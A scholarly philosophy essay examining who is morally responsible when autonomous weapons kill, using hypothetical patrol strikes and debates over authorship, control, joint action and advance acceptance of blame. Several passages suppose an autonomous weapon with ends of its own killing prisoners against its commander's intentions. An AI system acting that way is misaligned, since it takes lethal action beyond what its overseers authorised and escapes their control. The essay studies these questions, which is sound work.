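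Only 51% of respondents were comfortable making moral judgements about the drone, and 72% about the artificial intelligence. Those who were comfortable applied the same norms to the machines as to the pilot, and more than 80% said that the agent should launch the strike. But whether the agent launched or cancelled the strike affected blame differently for humans than for machines. Malle and colleagues suggest this was because people made different assumptions about how far each agent was part of the military chain of command.

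The respondents who wouldn't judge the drone may have thought of it as a tool, in which case the strong form of Sparrow's argument would appeal to them much less. Those who did judge the machines evidently didn't think a machine should hold back where a human should strike. But the question was what the agent should do once the decision had been left to it, so someone could answer "launch" and still think it disrespectful of the army to have left the decision to a machine.

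Public opposition to autonomous weapons also varies with circumstances. In survey experiments published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans supported the weapons more when other countries were developing them or when using them would protect American troops. This is a problem for Sparrow's comparison with mutilating corpses, which most people would still regard as disrespectful if the enemy started doing it. But people might think that saving their own soldiers' lives sometimes justifies an insult, so greater support doesn't show that they no longer find the weapons insulting.

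A better experiment to test Sparrow's claim would describe a strike like A, in which a human and a machine are equally accurate and kill only lawful targets. It would ask whether the strike disrespects the crew, not just whether respondents support it, because someone can oppose autonomous weapons simply for fear that they will malfunction. The choice of respondents would also matter, because if the insult depends on shared conventions, the understanding of the people under attack seems at least as relevant as that of the public whose army is attacking.

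Even a clear result would not settle the moral question. Suppose that most people in some country think it degrading to be killed by a soldier of a lower caste. An army would still not wrong its enemies by letting soldiers of every caste fight. Sparrow therefore has to explain why the convention about robots deserves more deference than the one about caste. He could say that it reflects a reasonable concern that someone should take a decision to kill seriously. But then his objection would rest on that concern rather than on the convention, and we would need to know whether attack A really conflicts with it. In the *EIA Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), from Ethics & International Affairs, he also accepted that the convention may not last, since people might one day see nothing especially disrespectful in sending a robot to kill someone.

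### Killing for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that a soldier should kill only the right people and do so for the right reasons, and that a machine can't meet the second condition because it can't act for reasons at all. On most philosophical accounts, an agent who acts for a reason has beliefs and desires, or takes some fact to count in favour of what he does. A weapon may detect that a vehicle has a gun, but it doesn't take that fact to count in favour of firing.

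Purves and colleagues support this with two examples. A sociopath follows the laws of war perfectly but is unmoved by the deaths he causes. A racist joins the army to kill members of a group he hates, but kills only those the law allows him to. Most of us would be reluctant to send either man to war, although neither kills anyone he shouldn't. They think we should be reluctant to send autonomous weapons for a similar reason. Armies no doubt already contain some sociopaths, but Purves and colleagues reply that failing to screen out a few is different from deliberately sending large numbers.

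Purves and colleagues claim only that there is a strong reason against deploying autonomous weapons, which other reasons could outweigh. Critics sometimes overstate this conclusion. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, calls the argument unsound and presents it as showing that deploying such weapons is impermissible. Those other reasons might be that the weapons make far fewer mistakes than soldiers do, or that they keep soldiers safer. Strawser argued in 2010 that armies fighting a just war should avoid exposing their own people to unnecessary risk, which for him justifies using drones, just as it justified using tanks and planes. In attack A, for example, a gunner would have had to face the armoured car's own gun.

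The right-reasons argument requires a killing to express the right reasons. A killing that expressed a gunner's hatred would be attributable to him in Watson's sense but would not be done for the right reasons.

One objection is that soldiers often kill for bad reasons. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that, as far as reasons for acting are concerned, a weapon that can't act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably act for the right one.

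Suppose that ten gunners each destroy a vehicle like the one in attack A, nine to stop the enemy's advance and one out of hatred, and that ten autonomous weapons, which have no reasons, each destroy one too. If the wrong is killing for a bad reason, it occurs in one of the gunners' attacks and none of the weapons'. If the wrong is killing without a good reason, it occurs in one of the gunners' attacks and all ten of the weapons'. So the objection succeeds only if killing for no reason is better than killing for a bad one. That seems right if the concern is malice. But if respecting the crew means treating their lives as something that only a good reason could justify taking, none of the weapons' attacks respects them.

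Attack A provides a better objection. An artillery shell doesn't act for reasons either, and nobody thinks it should. We ask about the reasons of the person who fired it. The commander in attack A released the weapons to stop enemy armour, which is as good a reason as most gunners have. Purves and colleagues could reply that an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, chooses whom to kill. But if "choosing" just means finding a vehicle that matches a description, it's hard to see why the choice needs a reason beyond the commander's.

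Purves and colleagues accept that, on their view, a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians would be open to a serious objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary mine. The objection is that it would select its victims without having the right reasons. Such a mine would be much better than an ordinary one in one way, since it would spare people who should not be killed, and Purves and colleagues allow that its benefits might outweigh the objection. Even so, it is strange that giving a mine the ability to spare civilians would create a new objection to it.

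### Permission that a machine can't receive

In a later paper with Skerker, Purves and Jenkins conceded that the right-reasons argument can be used both for and against autonomous weapons, because a weapon that can't act for good reasons can't act for bad ones either. Their new argument is about permission.

In their view, a soldier who attacks an enemy soldier within the rules of war doesn't wrong him, because each has given up the right not to be attacked by the other. They think soldiers give up this right, though not by literally signing it away, because everyone has a duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones, and armies can't protect their people unless enemy soldiers give up some of their rights. In return, each soldier may attack the other side.

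Skerker and colleagues argue that people can give up their right not to be killed only to someone capable of having duties. That person must understand the value of a human life, which they think requires having a life that matters to oneself and will end. A machine has no such life, so soldiers can't have given it permission to kill them. A commander also can't pass the permission they gave her on to the machine. Likewise, a client who lets an accountant see her financial papers hasn't allowed him to send them to another firm, and an executive can't have his seven-year-old daughter take over his negotiations.

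If Skerker and colleagues are right, the crew in attack A were wronged even though they were lawful targets. The argument requires the killing to have an author with moral understanding, but the killing need not express that understanding. A gunner who fires out of hatred may still be able to act for moral reasons, which is enough. A sociopath who enjoys killing is not able to, and neither are children or trained dogs, so on this argument they would all wrong the soldiers they killed.

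Skerker and colleagues also reply to the comparison with long-range weapons. A missile officer on a submarine may never see his victims, but he decides to target them and can think about the seriousness of what he is doing. A soldier who fires a gun also does the targeting himself, whereas an autonomous weapon, they say, does the targeting itself.

They consider a dilemma. If a weapon is unsophisticated, it is just a means by which the commander kills. If it is sophisticated enough to follow the rules of war, it must be a moral agent, so soldiers could give up their rights to it. They accept the first claim but dispute the second by distinguishing moral mistakes, such as giving too little weight to civilian lives, from other mistakes, such as taking a camera for a gun or reacting too slowly. A machine with no moral judgement might still follow the rules better than soldiers do, because it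 sees more clearly and reacts faster.

This is a good reply to the second half of the dilemma, but accepting the first half greatly weakens the argument about attack A. The patrol's weapons can't weigh an attack's military value against the harm it may do. If that makes them unsophisticated, the commander killed the crew with a tool and didn't wrong them. If engineers then improved the weapons until they could assess each attack as well as a conscientious officer, the same strike on the same crew would violate their rights. Skerker and colleagues could say that the improved weapon has taken over the commander's decision. But she would still have decided to attack armed vehicles, and the improved weapon would only be better at carrying out that decision lawfully.

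The argument also assumes that soldiers on both sides of a war have given up the same rights. Some philosophers think soldiers lose their right not to be attacked only if they threaten others unjustly. In the patrol case, the crew are serving an aggressor, so on this view they have already lost the right, whether or not they gave it up to anyone. Skerker and colleagues say they mainly aim to explain why people find killing by machines repugnant, and that people who believe in the equality of soldiers would feel this repugnance even if the belief were false. That may be true, but an aversion that rests on a false belief wouldn't show that the crew were wronged.

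### The ability to hold fire

In *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the political theorist Alex Leveringhaus argues that a human's ability to refrain from killing is valuable. A soldier with a legitimate target in his sights can still decide not to shoot, perhaps out of pity, whereas a working autonomous weapon that finds such a target will attack it.

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a chance to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell wrote that he didn't fire, partly because of the trousers. A man holding up his trousers seemed to him a fellow creature rather than a fascist.

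Something similar could happen in attack A if the armoured car had stopped because its driver was being sick at the side of the road. The law would still allow a gunner to destroy the car, but he might wait or let it go, whereas the weapon would detect only a vehicle that matched its description.

One objection is that the crew have no right to mercy, so the patrol doesn't deprive them of anything they could claim. A defender can accept this and still say that it is better for people to face an enemy who could spare them, and not just because more of them would survive. Programming the weapons to spare one crew in fifty at random would also save lives, but nobody would have shown those crews mercy.

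A soldier who is free to refrain from killing a legitimate target is also free to shoot a prisoner, and soldiers sometimes do. If Leveringhaus were making a claim about results, its truth would depend on whether soldiers show more mercy than cruelty. His argument is better understood as a claim about the value of human agency, but then he must explain why this value is worth the lives of prisoners whom a more reliable weapon might save.

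Long-range weapons are a further difficulty. A gunner can't call back a shell, and the person who lays an anti-tank mine may be asleep when it explodes. MacIntosh, who defends some uses of "fire-and-forget" weapons, discusses an objection by the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell. She argues that the moment just before a weapon kills someone is the last chance to reconsider, and that leaving no human to decide then may be an abdication of moral and legal responsibility for the killing. If she is right, her objection applies to the mine as well as the patrol. Leveringhaus's defenders could reply that circumstances have only seconds or minutes to change after a shell is fired, whereas the patrol lasts two hours. That distinguishes the patrol from the shell, but not from the mine, which may lie in the road for weeks.

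Leveringhaus's argument requires human control up to the last moment, rather than authorship or expression. The minelayer killed the tank's crew even though he couldn't change his mind when it arrived. If the army gave the commander a live picture and a button to stop each strike, it would meet Leveringhaus's requirement without increasing her authorship of the strikes she allowed. He gives a reason to want a human watching in attack A, but he doesn't show that the killing belonged to nobody when no human was watching.

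### Agent-regret

Bernard Williams's example of agent-regret is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Other people will rightly try to comfort him by pointing out that he wasn't to blame, but Williams thinks we would have some doubts about a driver who accepted this comfort too easily.

Agent-regret requires only authorship. It matters to the driver that he was the one who killed the child, and he isn't making a mistake.

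Soldiers can have similar feelings about lawful killings. CERL (2022), an ethics and law centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a paper on moral injury that discusses suicidal guilt over justified or excused killings and whether such guilt must rest on an error. Williams's example suggests that the guilt need not be wholly mistaken. The soldier may be wrong to think he is guilty but right to think the death concerns him in a way it doesn't concern anyone else. Attack A differs from the lorry accident because the commander meant to kill crews like this one. She might be glad the attack succeeded and still be troubled that she had to kill people to stop their vehicle.

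Suppose the commander reads the patrol's log the next morning, shrugs, and says the weapon did it. Many people would think she was avoiding something. Skerker and colleagues say that a morally mature person may need a quiet moment after a killing, though they accept that an experienced soldier may not feel much. They require only that whoever kills be *able* to feel the weight of it, and the commander meets that requirement.

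But all this assumes that she killed the crew. It shows that attribution matters where it exists, not that every killing must have an author. When a falling branch kills a child, nobody can feel agent-regret as the lorry driver does. We don't think this makes the death worse than if somebody had sawn the branch off and caused it to fall.

A defender could reply that people plan deaths in war, unlike deaths from falling branches. It seems wrong for a state to arrange its killing so that none of its citizens ever has to think "I killed them". One might also hope that soldiers who must live with that thought will be slower to kill, but this argument depends on outcomes and would fail if autonomous weapons turned out to be more restrained than soldiers. Purves and colleagues accept that a machine, like a sociopath, is spared the psychological harm of making hard moral choices, but they conclude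 that society should take more care to send only people who can reasonably make such choices, rather than send machines.

The complaint about the state can be compared to one about firing squads. Some have given one member a rifle loaded with a blank, so that everyone can hope he didn't fire a fatal shot. We may object that this helps people avoid the truth about what they have done. The same objection would apply to an army that taught its commanders to say "the weapon did it", but only if the commanders had done the killing. If nobody was the author of the crew's deaths in attack A, the army would not be hiding any such truth.

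## Whether a killing by an autonomous weapon is the commander's act

An army that teaches its commanders to say "the weapon did it" is hiding something only if the killing was the commander's act. In the patrol case, engineers designed the weapons and wrote the software that compares sensor readings with a target description. The commander set that description, the area and the period, and released the weapons. No human on her side did anything after that. In attack A, one weapon's sensors detected the armoured car, its software found a match, and it fired, killing the crew.

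### How an act takes in its consequences

Suppose a man turns a key and opens a door, startling a burglar, who falls down the stairs and dies. We can say that the man turned a key, opened a door, startled a burglar or killed him. In 1965 the American philosopher Joel Feinberg named this the accordion effect, because we can squeeze what someone did down to a small movement or stretch it to include the results. He thought we can usually say that a person did what their act caused.

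Donald Davidson, in "Agency" (1971), argued that a man who kills by moving his hand performs only one action, which has several true descriptions. He moves his hand, and the effects follow without any further action by him. If so, the commander didn't have to do anything more when the weapon fired. Her releasing the weapon was the killing, although nobody could truly describe it that way until the crew had died. This sounds odd if she was doing something else at the time of the strike, but someone who posts a letter bomb may also be doing something else when it explodes.

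Davidson also held that something is a person's action only if it is intentional under some description. If a man empties a cup of coffee because he thinks it is tea, spilling the coffee is still his action, since he meant to spill what was in the cup. Elizabeth Anscombe had made the underlying point in *Intention* (1957). Someone may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's plank, so what he does is intentional under one description and not under the other. The commander's release of the weapon was intentional as an attack on enemy vehicles but not as the killing of a farmer. Killing the farmer could still have been the commander's action.

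The weapon also killed the crew, in the way that a ball breaks a window. The commander can still have killed them, just as the boy who threw the ball broke the window. The two claims conflict only if the weapon's part in the killing is more like another person's than like a ball's.

### Where the accordion stops

A shopkeeper sells a kitchen knife to a woman who uses it to murder her husband. The sale helped cause his death, but the shopkeeper didn't kill him. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré explained cases like this by the rule that we don't normally trace a harm back through the free, deliberate and informed act of another person who meant to bring it about.

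If the second person's act isn't informed, the rule doesn't apply. If a nurse gives an injection without knowing that someone has swapped the medicine for poison, the person who swapped it is the murderer. Feinberg added that the more we could have expected another person's choice, the less it breaks the connection. A shopkeeper who sells a knife to a woman screaming that she will kill her husband is more responsible for a resulting killing than one who sells it to a quiet customer.

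The rule explains why we look to the commander in attack A and not to the engineers. She knew what the weapons were for and how often they went wrong, and she chose to release them. In C2, where a test officer hid the fault, she did not know about it, so her release doesn't stand between him and the deaths. He resembles the person who swapped the medicine, except that he didn't want anyone to die. (The crew of the armoured car also chose to drive into the area, but they had no idea that the weapons were there.)

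Between the release and the crew's deaths, the only "choice" was the weapon's. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that an AI system is not a moral agent because it cannot choose not to act as it does. They mark a machine's decisions with an asterisk to distinguish them from human ones. The weapon makes this kind of decision when it matches a car to a description, and the decision is neither free nor deliberate.

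If a man sets his dog on three burglars, the bite is attributable to him even though the dog chose which burglar to bite. The dog has more of a mind than any weapon in the patrol, which suggests that a weapon's choice of target doesn't interrupt the chain either, even if some agents without free will could.

Comparisons with other weapons support the same answer. An artillery shell doesn't select anything, and the person who fires it kills whoever is there. A mine selects crudely, by responding to weight. A mine that could tell an armoured car from a tractor would select better, but the minelayer would still have killed the crew of any armoured car it destroyed.

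In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow tries to distinguish autonomous weapons from landmines. He reserves "autonomous" for weapons complex enough that, even when they work perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what they will attack and why. The patrol's commander can't predict which vehicles the weapons will strike, but she can explain why they struck the one in attack A.

An order to a human subordinate is different. Suppose the commander sends a lieutenant into the same area with orders to destroy armed vehicles, and he fires on the armoured car. It is more natural to say that he killed the crew and she had them killed. He could have refused. If he shoots soldiers who have surrendered, against her orders, that killing is his, although she may be at fault for failing to control him. When a weapon takes the lieutenant's place, nobody does what he did. One human author is enough to meet the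 attribution requirement. A defender of the requirement could still say that part of the killing now belongs to nobody, but the same part is missing when a mine destroys the car.

Attack D, in which a weapon with goals of its own kills prisoners, is closer to the lieutenant's case. Sparrow thinks such a weapon's choice breaks the link between the killing and the commander, and three philosophers have proposed ways to restore it.

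### Control over a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control. He also assumes that autonomous weapons are minimal agents, which can form beliefs and make decisions but cannot be responsible for what they do. He then asks what the commander controls.

On his definition, a person controls an outcome if there is an order she can give such that the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if she gave it, and in none of them if she did not. A commander who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time has this control over the bombing. The patrol's commander lacks such control over the strike on the armoured car, because the weapons might have hit something else, or nothing, if the car had taken another road.

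But she does control whether there is a patrol, during which the weapons may hit some targets or none. Himmelreich calls this a "probabilistic outcome" and argues that control over it is enough to make her answerable for the risk. He imagines a killer with two captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer doesn't control which captive dies, but is obviously responsible. In another example, a mountain rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger die. The commander hoped everyone would survive and may not be to blame, but others can still ask the commander to explain the decision. So it doesn't matter that the weapon in attack D did something its commander didn't want.

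Himmelreich treats attributability as one aspect of holding people responsible, alongside answerability and accountability. He describes it as a reaction to a person's character or practical commitments, so it concerns what an act expresses about the person, not whether the person is its author. The patrol shows what the commander is committed to, but it shows the same commitments whether the weapons hit ten vehicles or none.

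Himmelreich raises the best objection himself, which is that the commander seems responsible for *this* strike and not just for a risk. He sets out three claims that cannot all be true:

1. The commander does not control the particular strike.
2. Responsibility requires control.
3. The commander is responsible for the particular strike.

He rejects the third. Others would keep it and reject a different one. Angela Smith's theory, for example, bases responsibility on a person's judgements instead of her control.

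This concession is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use his argument to satisfy the attribution requirement, because that requirement applies to each killing. If the patrol destroys ten vehicles, the commander answers for one risk, the same one she would have answered for if nobody had died. It is also unclear how much the probabilistic outcome adds. Once she releases the weapons, they are bound to hit either some targets or none, so she controls that outcome only by controlling the release, and Sparrow never denied that she controls the release.

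But authorship doesn't depend on this kind of control. The killer with the machine killed the captive who died, and the careful driver killed the child without controlling whether a child would run out. Himmelreich allows that the killer may be responsible for that particular captive's death, even if his responsibility rests on control over something more general.

### Agent or instrument

Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, thinks Sparrow's problem depends on a confusion. If a weapon is a moral agent, it is responsible for what it does, and it may also have rights, so switching it off could wrong it. If it isn't, the people who made and used it are responsible, to the extent that they knew or should have known what they were contributing to and could have done otherwise. If no one could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, morally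 no different from any other equipment failure in war.

He compares a weapon with an institution. If people have settled on a procedure for making decisions, he thinks it makes no moral difference whether software or an office full of workers carries it out. Alex Leveringhaus similarly argues in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) that autonomous weapons are best seen as carrying out targeting decisions that their programmers made.

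In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), which gives the full version of his argument, Robillard calls it incoherent to suppose that a machine makes genuine decisions but isn't morally responsible for them. Sparrow's best reply is that children already make genuine decisions without being morally responsible for them. He places child soldiers and autonomous weapons in a category between tools and moral agents, with fuzzy boundaries at both ends. He adds that people often try to eliminate this category by treating everything in it as either a tool or a moral agent, and that this isn't always convincing for children.

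Robillard could answer that responsibility comes in degrees, since he says that an autonomous weapon would be responsible in proportion to its autonomy. That answer suits a boy of fifteen, who is partly responsible for what he does. It is less convincing for a child of six, who makes many decisions but is responsible for very few of them. It also fits badly with Robillard's claim that there are only two possibilities.

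The patrol's weapons are outside this space, so Robillard's second possibility applies to them, but it is only roughly true that they carry out their makers' and users' decisions. Attack A carries out the commander's decision to strike armed vehicles. In attack B, nobody decided that an irrigation pipe should count as a gun, and if the software learned from examples, nobody wrote the rule that produced the mistake. Robillard concedes that what a weapon does may not match any individual's intentions, which he attributes to the blind spots in any collective project. He may be right, but then people's decisions led to the farmer's death without anyone having decided on it.

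### Killing together

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) looks for the author of the killing among people acting together. On his account, people perform a joint action when each intentionally does a part and correctly believes that together they will achieve an end that each has only because the others do. Each is individually responsible for the result, *jointly with the others*.

Miller illustrates this with a drone strike. A soldier reports that a man seems to be burying a bomb. A drone flies over, and analysts study close-up pictures and correctly conclude that the man is burying a bomb. Their commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Miller holds that all of them are jointly responsible for killing the man, including the soldier who only reported him.

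If a machine replaces the analysts, it doesn't join the group. Miller argues that machines can't have ends of the required kind, because they have only the "ends" that someone programmed into them. The weapon therefore doesn't reduce any person's share in the killing. In *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, a policy note from April 2025, he says flatly that there is no moral responsibility gap, but in the later article he says only that "arguably" there isn't one.

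The more cautious wording seems right, because shared ends explain some killings much better than others. Everyone in the drone crew wanted this man dead if he was burying a bomb. In attack B nobody wanted a farmer dead, and in attack C everyone involved wanted the weapon to hold fire. Those deaths are side effects of a joint action. Miller discusses a case much like B, in which a weapon that nobody can override mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. He thinks the leaders who deployed it are responsible if they ignored the risks, and that informed designers and makers share that responsibility. But it comes from what people knew or should have known, not from an end they shared, and nobody in C knew or should have known about the fault.

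Even in attack A the group may be smaller than it looks, because a programmer who wrote image-matching software for any buyer may never have aimed to destroy armoured cars. Miller assumes that using weapons nobody can override is unacceptable, so he works out his account mainly for weapons that are supervised more closely than the patrol's.

### Someone, or this person

Miller also distinguishes selecting a target before a mission from selecting one during it. American planners chose Osama bin Laden as a target before the raid to kill or capture him, but someone on the raid still had to identify a particular man as bin Laden. Similarly, an army may decide beforehand to attack all enemy combatants in an area and later identify a particular person as one of them. In the patrol, the commander selected targets before the mission and the weapons selected them during it.

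The requirement could be that the death of *someone* fitting the description must be attributable to a human, or that the death of *this person* must be. The commander intended the weapons to kill the crews of enemy vehicles, but she had no intentions about Marek, the driver of the armoured car, because she had never heard of him.

This makes no difference to authorship. Davidson pointed out that whether an event is someone's action doesn't depend on how we describe it. If the commander killed the driver of the car, and Marek was the driver, then she killed Marek. Similarly, a man who puts poison in one jar on a supermarket shelf may not care who buys it, but he has murdered the woman who does.

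Expression is different, because it depends on what the agent had in mind. Marek's death shows that the commander was willing to kill people like him, for reasons that applied to all of them, but not what she thought of Marek himself. If the requirement demands more than this, a human must pick out each victim, and artillery crews who fire at a map reference don't do that either. One can still demand it, but that demand concerns how armies choose their targets, and we can settle who did the killing without it.

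The commander planned to kill someone who fit a general description. The farmer didn't fit it, so her plan doesn't cover him. If killing him was her act, it is because an act can be described as including its unintended results (the accordion effect).

### The three attacks

In attack A, the destruction of the vehicle can easily be counted as the commander's act. The commander set out to destroy vehicles of that kind, and the weapon destroyed this one because it was of that kind.

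In attack B the commander killed the farmer much as the careful driver killed the child, except that she knew the odds. Her decision to accept those odds expresses how she weighed civilian lives against the patrol's purpose. But it would have expressed the same judgment if every strike had hit an enemy, so we learn nothing more about her from the farmer's death.

Attack C is less clear. Antony Duff's driver, whose well-maintained steering fails, admits that he damaged the parked car. By the same standard, the commander killed the soldiers who had surrendered, because she released the weapon and it malfunctioned. Some people will object that it malfunctioned in her absence. But if the driver had got out before his car rolled down the hill into the parked one, he could hardly deny damaging it just because he was no longer inside.

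Porter and colleagues would answer differently. They also explain attributability as authorship, but set stricter conditions for it. The person must have been a cause of the event, had a practical chance to avoid causing it, and been able to foresee the consequences reasonably well. The commander meets all three conditions in A and B. In C she doesn't meet the third, unless foreseeing that any machine may go wrong somehow is enough. Himmelreich thinks that possibility is obvious to anyone, but he leaves open how improbable a result can be and still count as part of the risk someone took.

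The table gives the results, with attack D for comparison.

| Attack | Is the commander the author of the killing? | Does the killing express what she values? |
|---|---|---|
| A: enemy crew | Yes. The strike went as she planned, and nobody else's free choice came between. | Yes, but only in general terms. It shows her willingness to kill enemy crews, not an attitude to this one. |
| B: farmer | Yes, as the driver killed the child. She also knew the risk. | Her acceptance of the risk does. His death adds nothing to it. |
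| C: surrendered soldiers, unforeseeable fault | Yes in the thin sense. No if an author must be able to foresee the result. | No |
| D: prisoners, weapon with its own ends | Doubtful. It depends on whether the weapon's choice is enough like a person's. | No, unless she was indifferent to the danger of such a choice. |

### When many people have a share

The patrol case has an obvious candidate for author because one person released the weapons. Porter and colleagues describe a case with no obvious candidate. An operator on shore is steering an uncrewed cargo ship by remote control and sees that it is heading for another vessel. The connection fails before the operator can change course, and the ship switches automatically to autonomous mode. It is raining hard, and salt covers the camera lenses because nobody has maintained them properly. The software can't classify the other vessel in time.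 That vessel's crew expect the ship to give way, as the collision rules require, and realise too late that it won't. Several of them die in the collision.

Porter and colleagues analyse responsibility in the case in stages, beginning with causes. They count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the result. The causes therefore include the failed connection, the dirty lenses and the decision to approve the software. They then ask what duties each party had, who might be legally liable, and to whom the deaths are morally attributable.

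The failure to send a signal isn't attributable to the operator, who had no connection to send it through. The failure to warn the other crew might be, if the operator had a way to warn them. The ship's owner could have had the cameras cleaned and could probably have foreseen what might happen if they weren't. The manufacturer could have refused to approve the software, though it is less clear whether the manufacturer could have foreseen that the software's limits were serious enough to kill people. Porter and colleagues conclude that attributability is likely to be spread over many parties, and leave open whether a few with more control should carry more of it.

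Spreading responsibility helps avoid the "moral crumple zones" that Porter and colleagues warn of, where the nearest human absorbs the blame for a whole system's failure. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver faced criminal liability. She had been negligent, but so had others, since the car's engineering had well-documented failings. An army that wanted to satisfy the attribution requirement with little effort could treat its commanders the same way, naming one for every strike regardless of what that commander had actually decided.

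But several people's shares in a killing sometimes make it their joint act and sometimes do not. When a gun crew destroys a tank, one soldier loads, another aims and another fires. None of them could have done it alone, yet they killed the tank's crew together, and each can say "we killed them". The attribution requirement allows a killing to belong to several people together, and Miller's drone crew satisfies it in the same way.

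The owner neglected some cameras and the manufacturer approved some software, but they weren't doing anything together that amounted to sinking a ship. Each may be partly to blame for the deaths, and under Porter and colleagues' conditions the deaths are attributable to both. It is much less natural to say that either of them, or the two together, *killed* the sailors. The accordion effect lets us describe an action so that it includes its consequences, but it is doubtful whether it applies in the same way to a failure to clean a lens. If one of the parties is a company, someone also has to identify the humans in it who made these decisions. Porter and colleagues accept that a company's moral agency comes down to that of its members.

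The fault that a killing expresses is even harder to divide among several people. The owner's neglect may show meanness and the manufacturer's approval may show overconfidence, but neither is the fault a killing would express if one person had rammed the other vessel on purpose.

So it matters how an army organises a patrol. Suppose one officer writes the target description, another draws the boundaries of the area and a third schedules the release. If they are working on the same plan and know its purpose, they kill the armoured car's crew together, just as the gun crew would. But if each fills in one field of a form without knowing what the others have entered, and the system launches the weapons when the form is complete, it is hard to identify any person or group who killed the car's crew, even though every step is some human's act.

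## Accepting responsibility in advance and approving a machine's choice

If three officers each fill in part of a launch form and nobody can say who did the killing, the army could still appoint an officer to answer for every strike, and punish that officer whenever a strike turned out to be a crime. Someone would then be to blame for every unlawful killing, even if perhaps no person had done the killing.

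### The blank check

Champagne and Tonkens (2013) defend such an arrangement in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*. They accept Sparrow's demand that someone be responsible, and his reasons for ruling out the programmers and the robot, but they think he overlooks that someone could volunteer. A president or general could give a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do, even if this agreement is her only connection to their actions.

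The person who accepts responsibility in advance must hold a high enough office and know that the robots make their own decisions and may act immorally. She must also agree publicly and without coercion. If someone forces her, the responsibility arguably falls on whoever did so. Acceptance can be a condition of the office, since she can decline the office. She takes on the blame for what the robots do and punishments such as loss of rank, a fine or prison. She also gets the praise if they do something admirable.

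Champagne and Tonkens don't recommend using such robots. They hope the risk of punishment would make leaders careful, and they say nobody should deploy the robots if nobody will accept responsibility for them in advance. A cynic might expect a new general to replace each disgraced one and the carnage to resume. They reply that people learn from what happened to their predecessors, which seems plausible for a general who has watched a colleague go to prison. But deterrence would be a reason to adopt the scheme even if it made no killing attributable to the general who accepted responsibility.

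Champagne and Tonkens argue that an officer can make herself responsible for a robot's acts by agreement, much as speakers connected the word "chair" to chairs even though nothing about the furniture required that name. They expect the objection that responsibility requires her to have caused the act, or at least to have some weaker link to it that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, and they reject that requirement.

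A person can make some of another's acts count as his own by authorising them in advance. If a shareholder appoints a proxy, the proxy's raised hand counts as the shareholder's vote, even if the shareholder is asleep at the time. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), called a person who authorises a representative the "author" of the representative's authorised acts. But voting is doing whatever the rules count as voting, so people can change who has voted by changing the rules, and they can't change who killed someone that way. If a woman signs a document declaring that any murder her cousin commits next year will be hers, and he commits one, she hasn't murdered anybody. If she had asked him to do it, she would share in the murder with or without the document.

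Three hypothetical presidents have robots that kill prisoners. The first signed a blank check and sent the robots into battle. The second sent them without signing anything. The third took office when the robots were already fighting and could not be recalled, and she signed on her first day. The first two both sent the robots, so the killings are attributable to both or to neither. The third did nothing that led to any deaths, but on Champagne and Tonkens's view she is liable for them. So the signature creates liability, but the killings can be attributed to a president only if that president sent the robots.

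### Guarantors and ministers

The third president resembles someone who guarantees a debt. If a woman guarantees her brother's bank loan and he gambles the money away, the bank can collect from her. She can't complain, because she agreed to the terms, but nobody thinks she gambled. The bank only needs to be repaid, and it can get the money from her whether or not she was the one who lost it.

Punishment is different. If a mother offers to serve her son's prison sentence, a court will refuse, however well she understands the offer. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out that we are less strict about fines, which a friend may pay. Champagne and Tonkens themselves say that only those who deserve punishment should receive it. The president could have declined the office, so she has had a fair chance to avoid sanctions, as Watson requires, but it doesn't follow that she deserves prison for killing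 prisoners. She might deserve it for sending robots that she knew could kill prisoners, but she would deserve that whether or not she signed.

Praise is even harder to transfer. Suppose a robot shields a family from gunfire. Champagne and Tonkens would give the president the credit, though they admit this is less intuitive. But it would be absurd to call her brave. Likewise, the guarantor doesn't become good at business when her brother makes a fortune with his loan.

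A minister's responsibility is less like a debt. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, the British foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, whose department handled relations with Argentina, resigned. A minister owes Parliament an explanation and may have to give up the post, whether or not he made a mistake. Champagne and Tonkens give the example of a ship's captain, who accepts blame for what her officers do as part of the job. Such rules are sensible, because people supervise others more carefully if they expect to answer for them. A state may likewise have to pay compensation for what its soldiers did. But these rules don't make the invasion Carrington's act or an officer's theft the captain's.

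Accepting responsibility in advance can create a duty to explain, apologise, pay or resign. It can also reveal something about the person who accepts it. Champagne and Tonkens describe the president as "vouching for" the robots, and if she vouches for reckless ones she shows poor judgement. The vouching is attributable to her, but the killings are not unless she did something else to bring them about.

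In attack A, the lawful strike on the armoured car, there is no blame or punishment for anyone to accept. If someone who had no part in the patrol had signed a blank check for it, the signature would make almost no difference.

### The moral gambit

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, who study the ethics of defence technology, object that people who are responsible because of their rank are responsible in name only. In 2022 they proposed instead that the people who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon take a "moral gambit". Someone who takes it knows that the weapon may do things nobody can predict, does her best to limit the danger, and then goes ahead, hoping that nothing bad will happen but accepting moral responsibility if it does.

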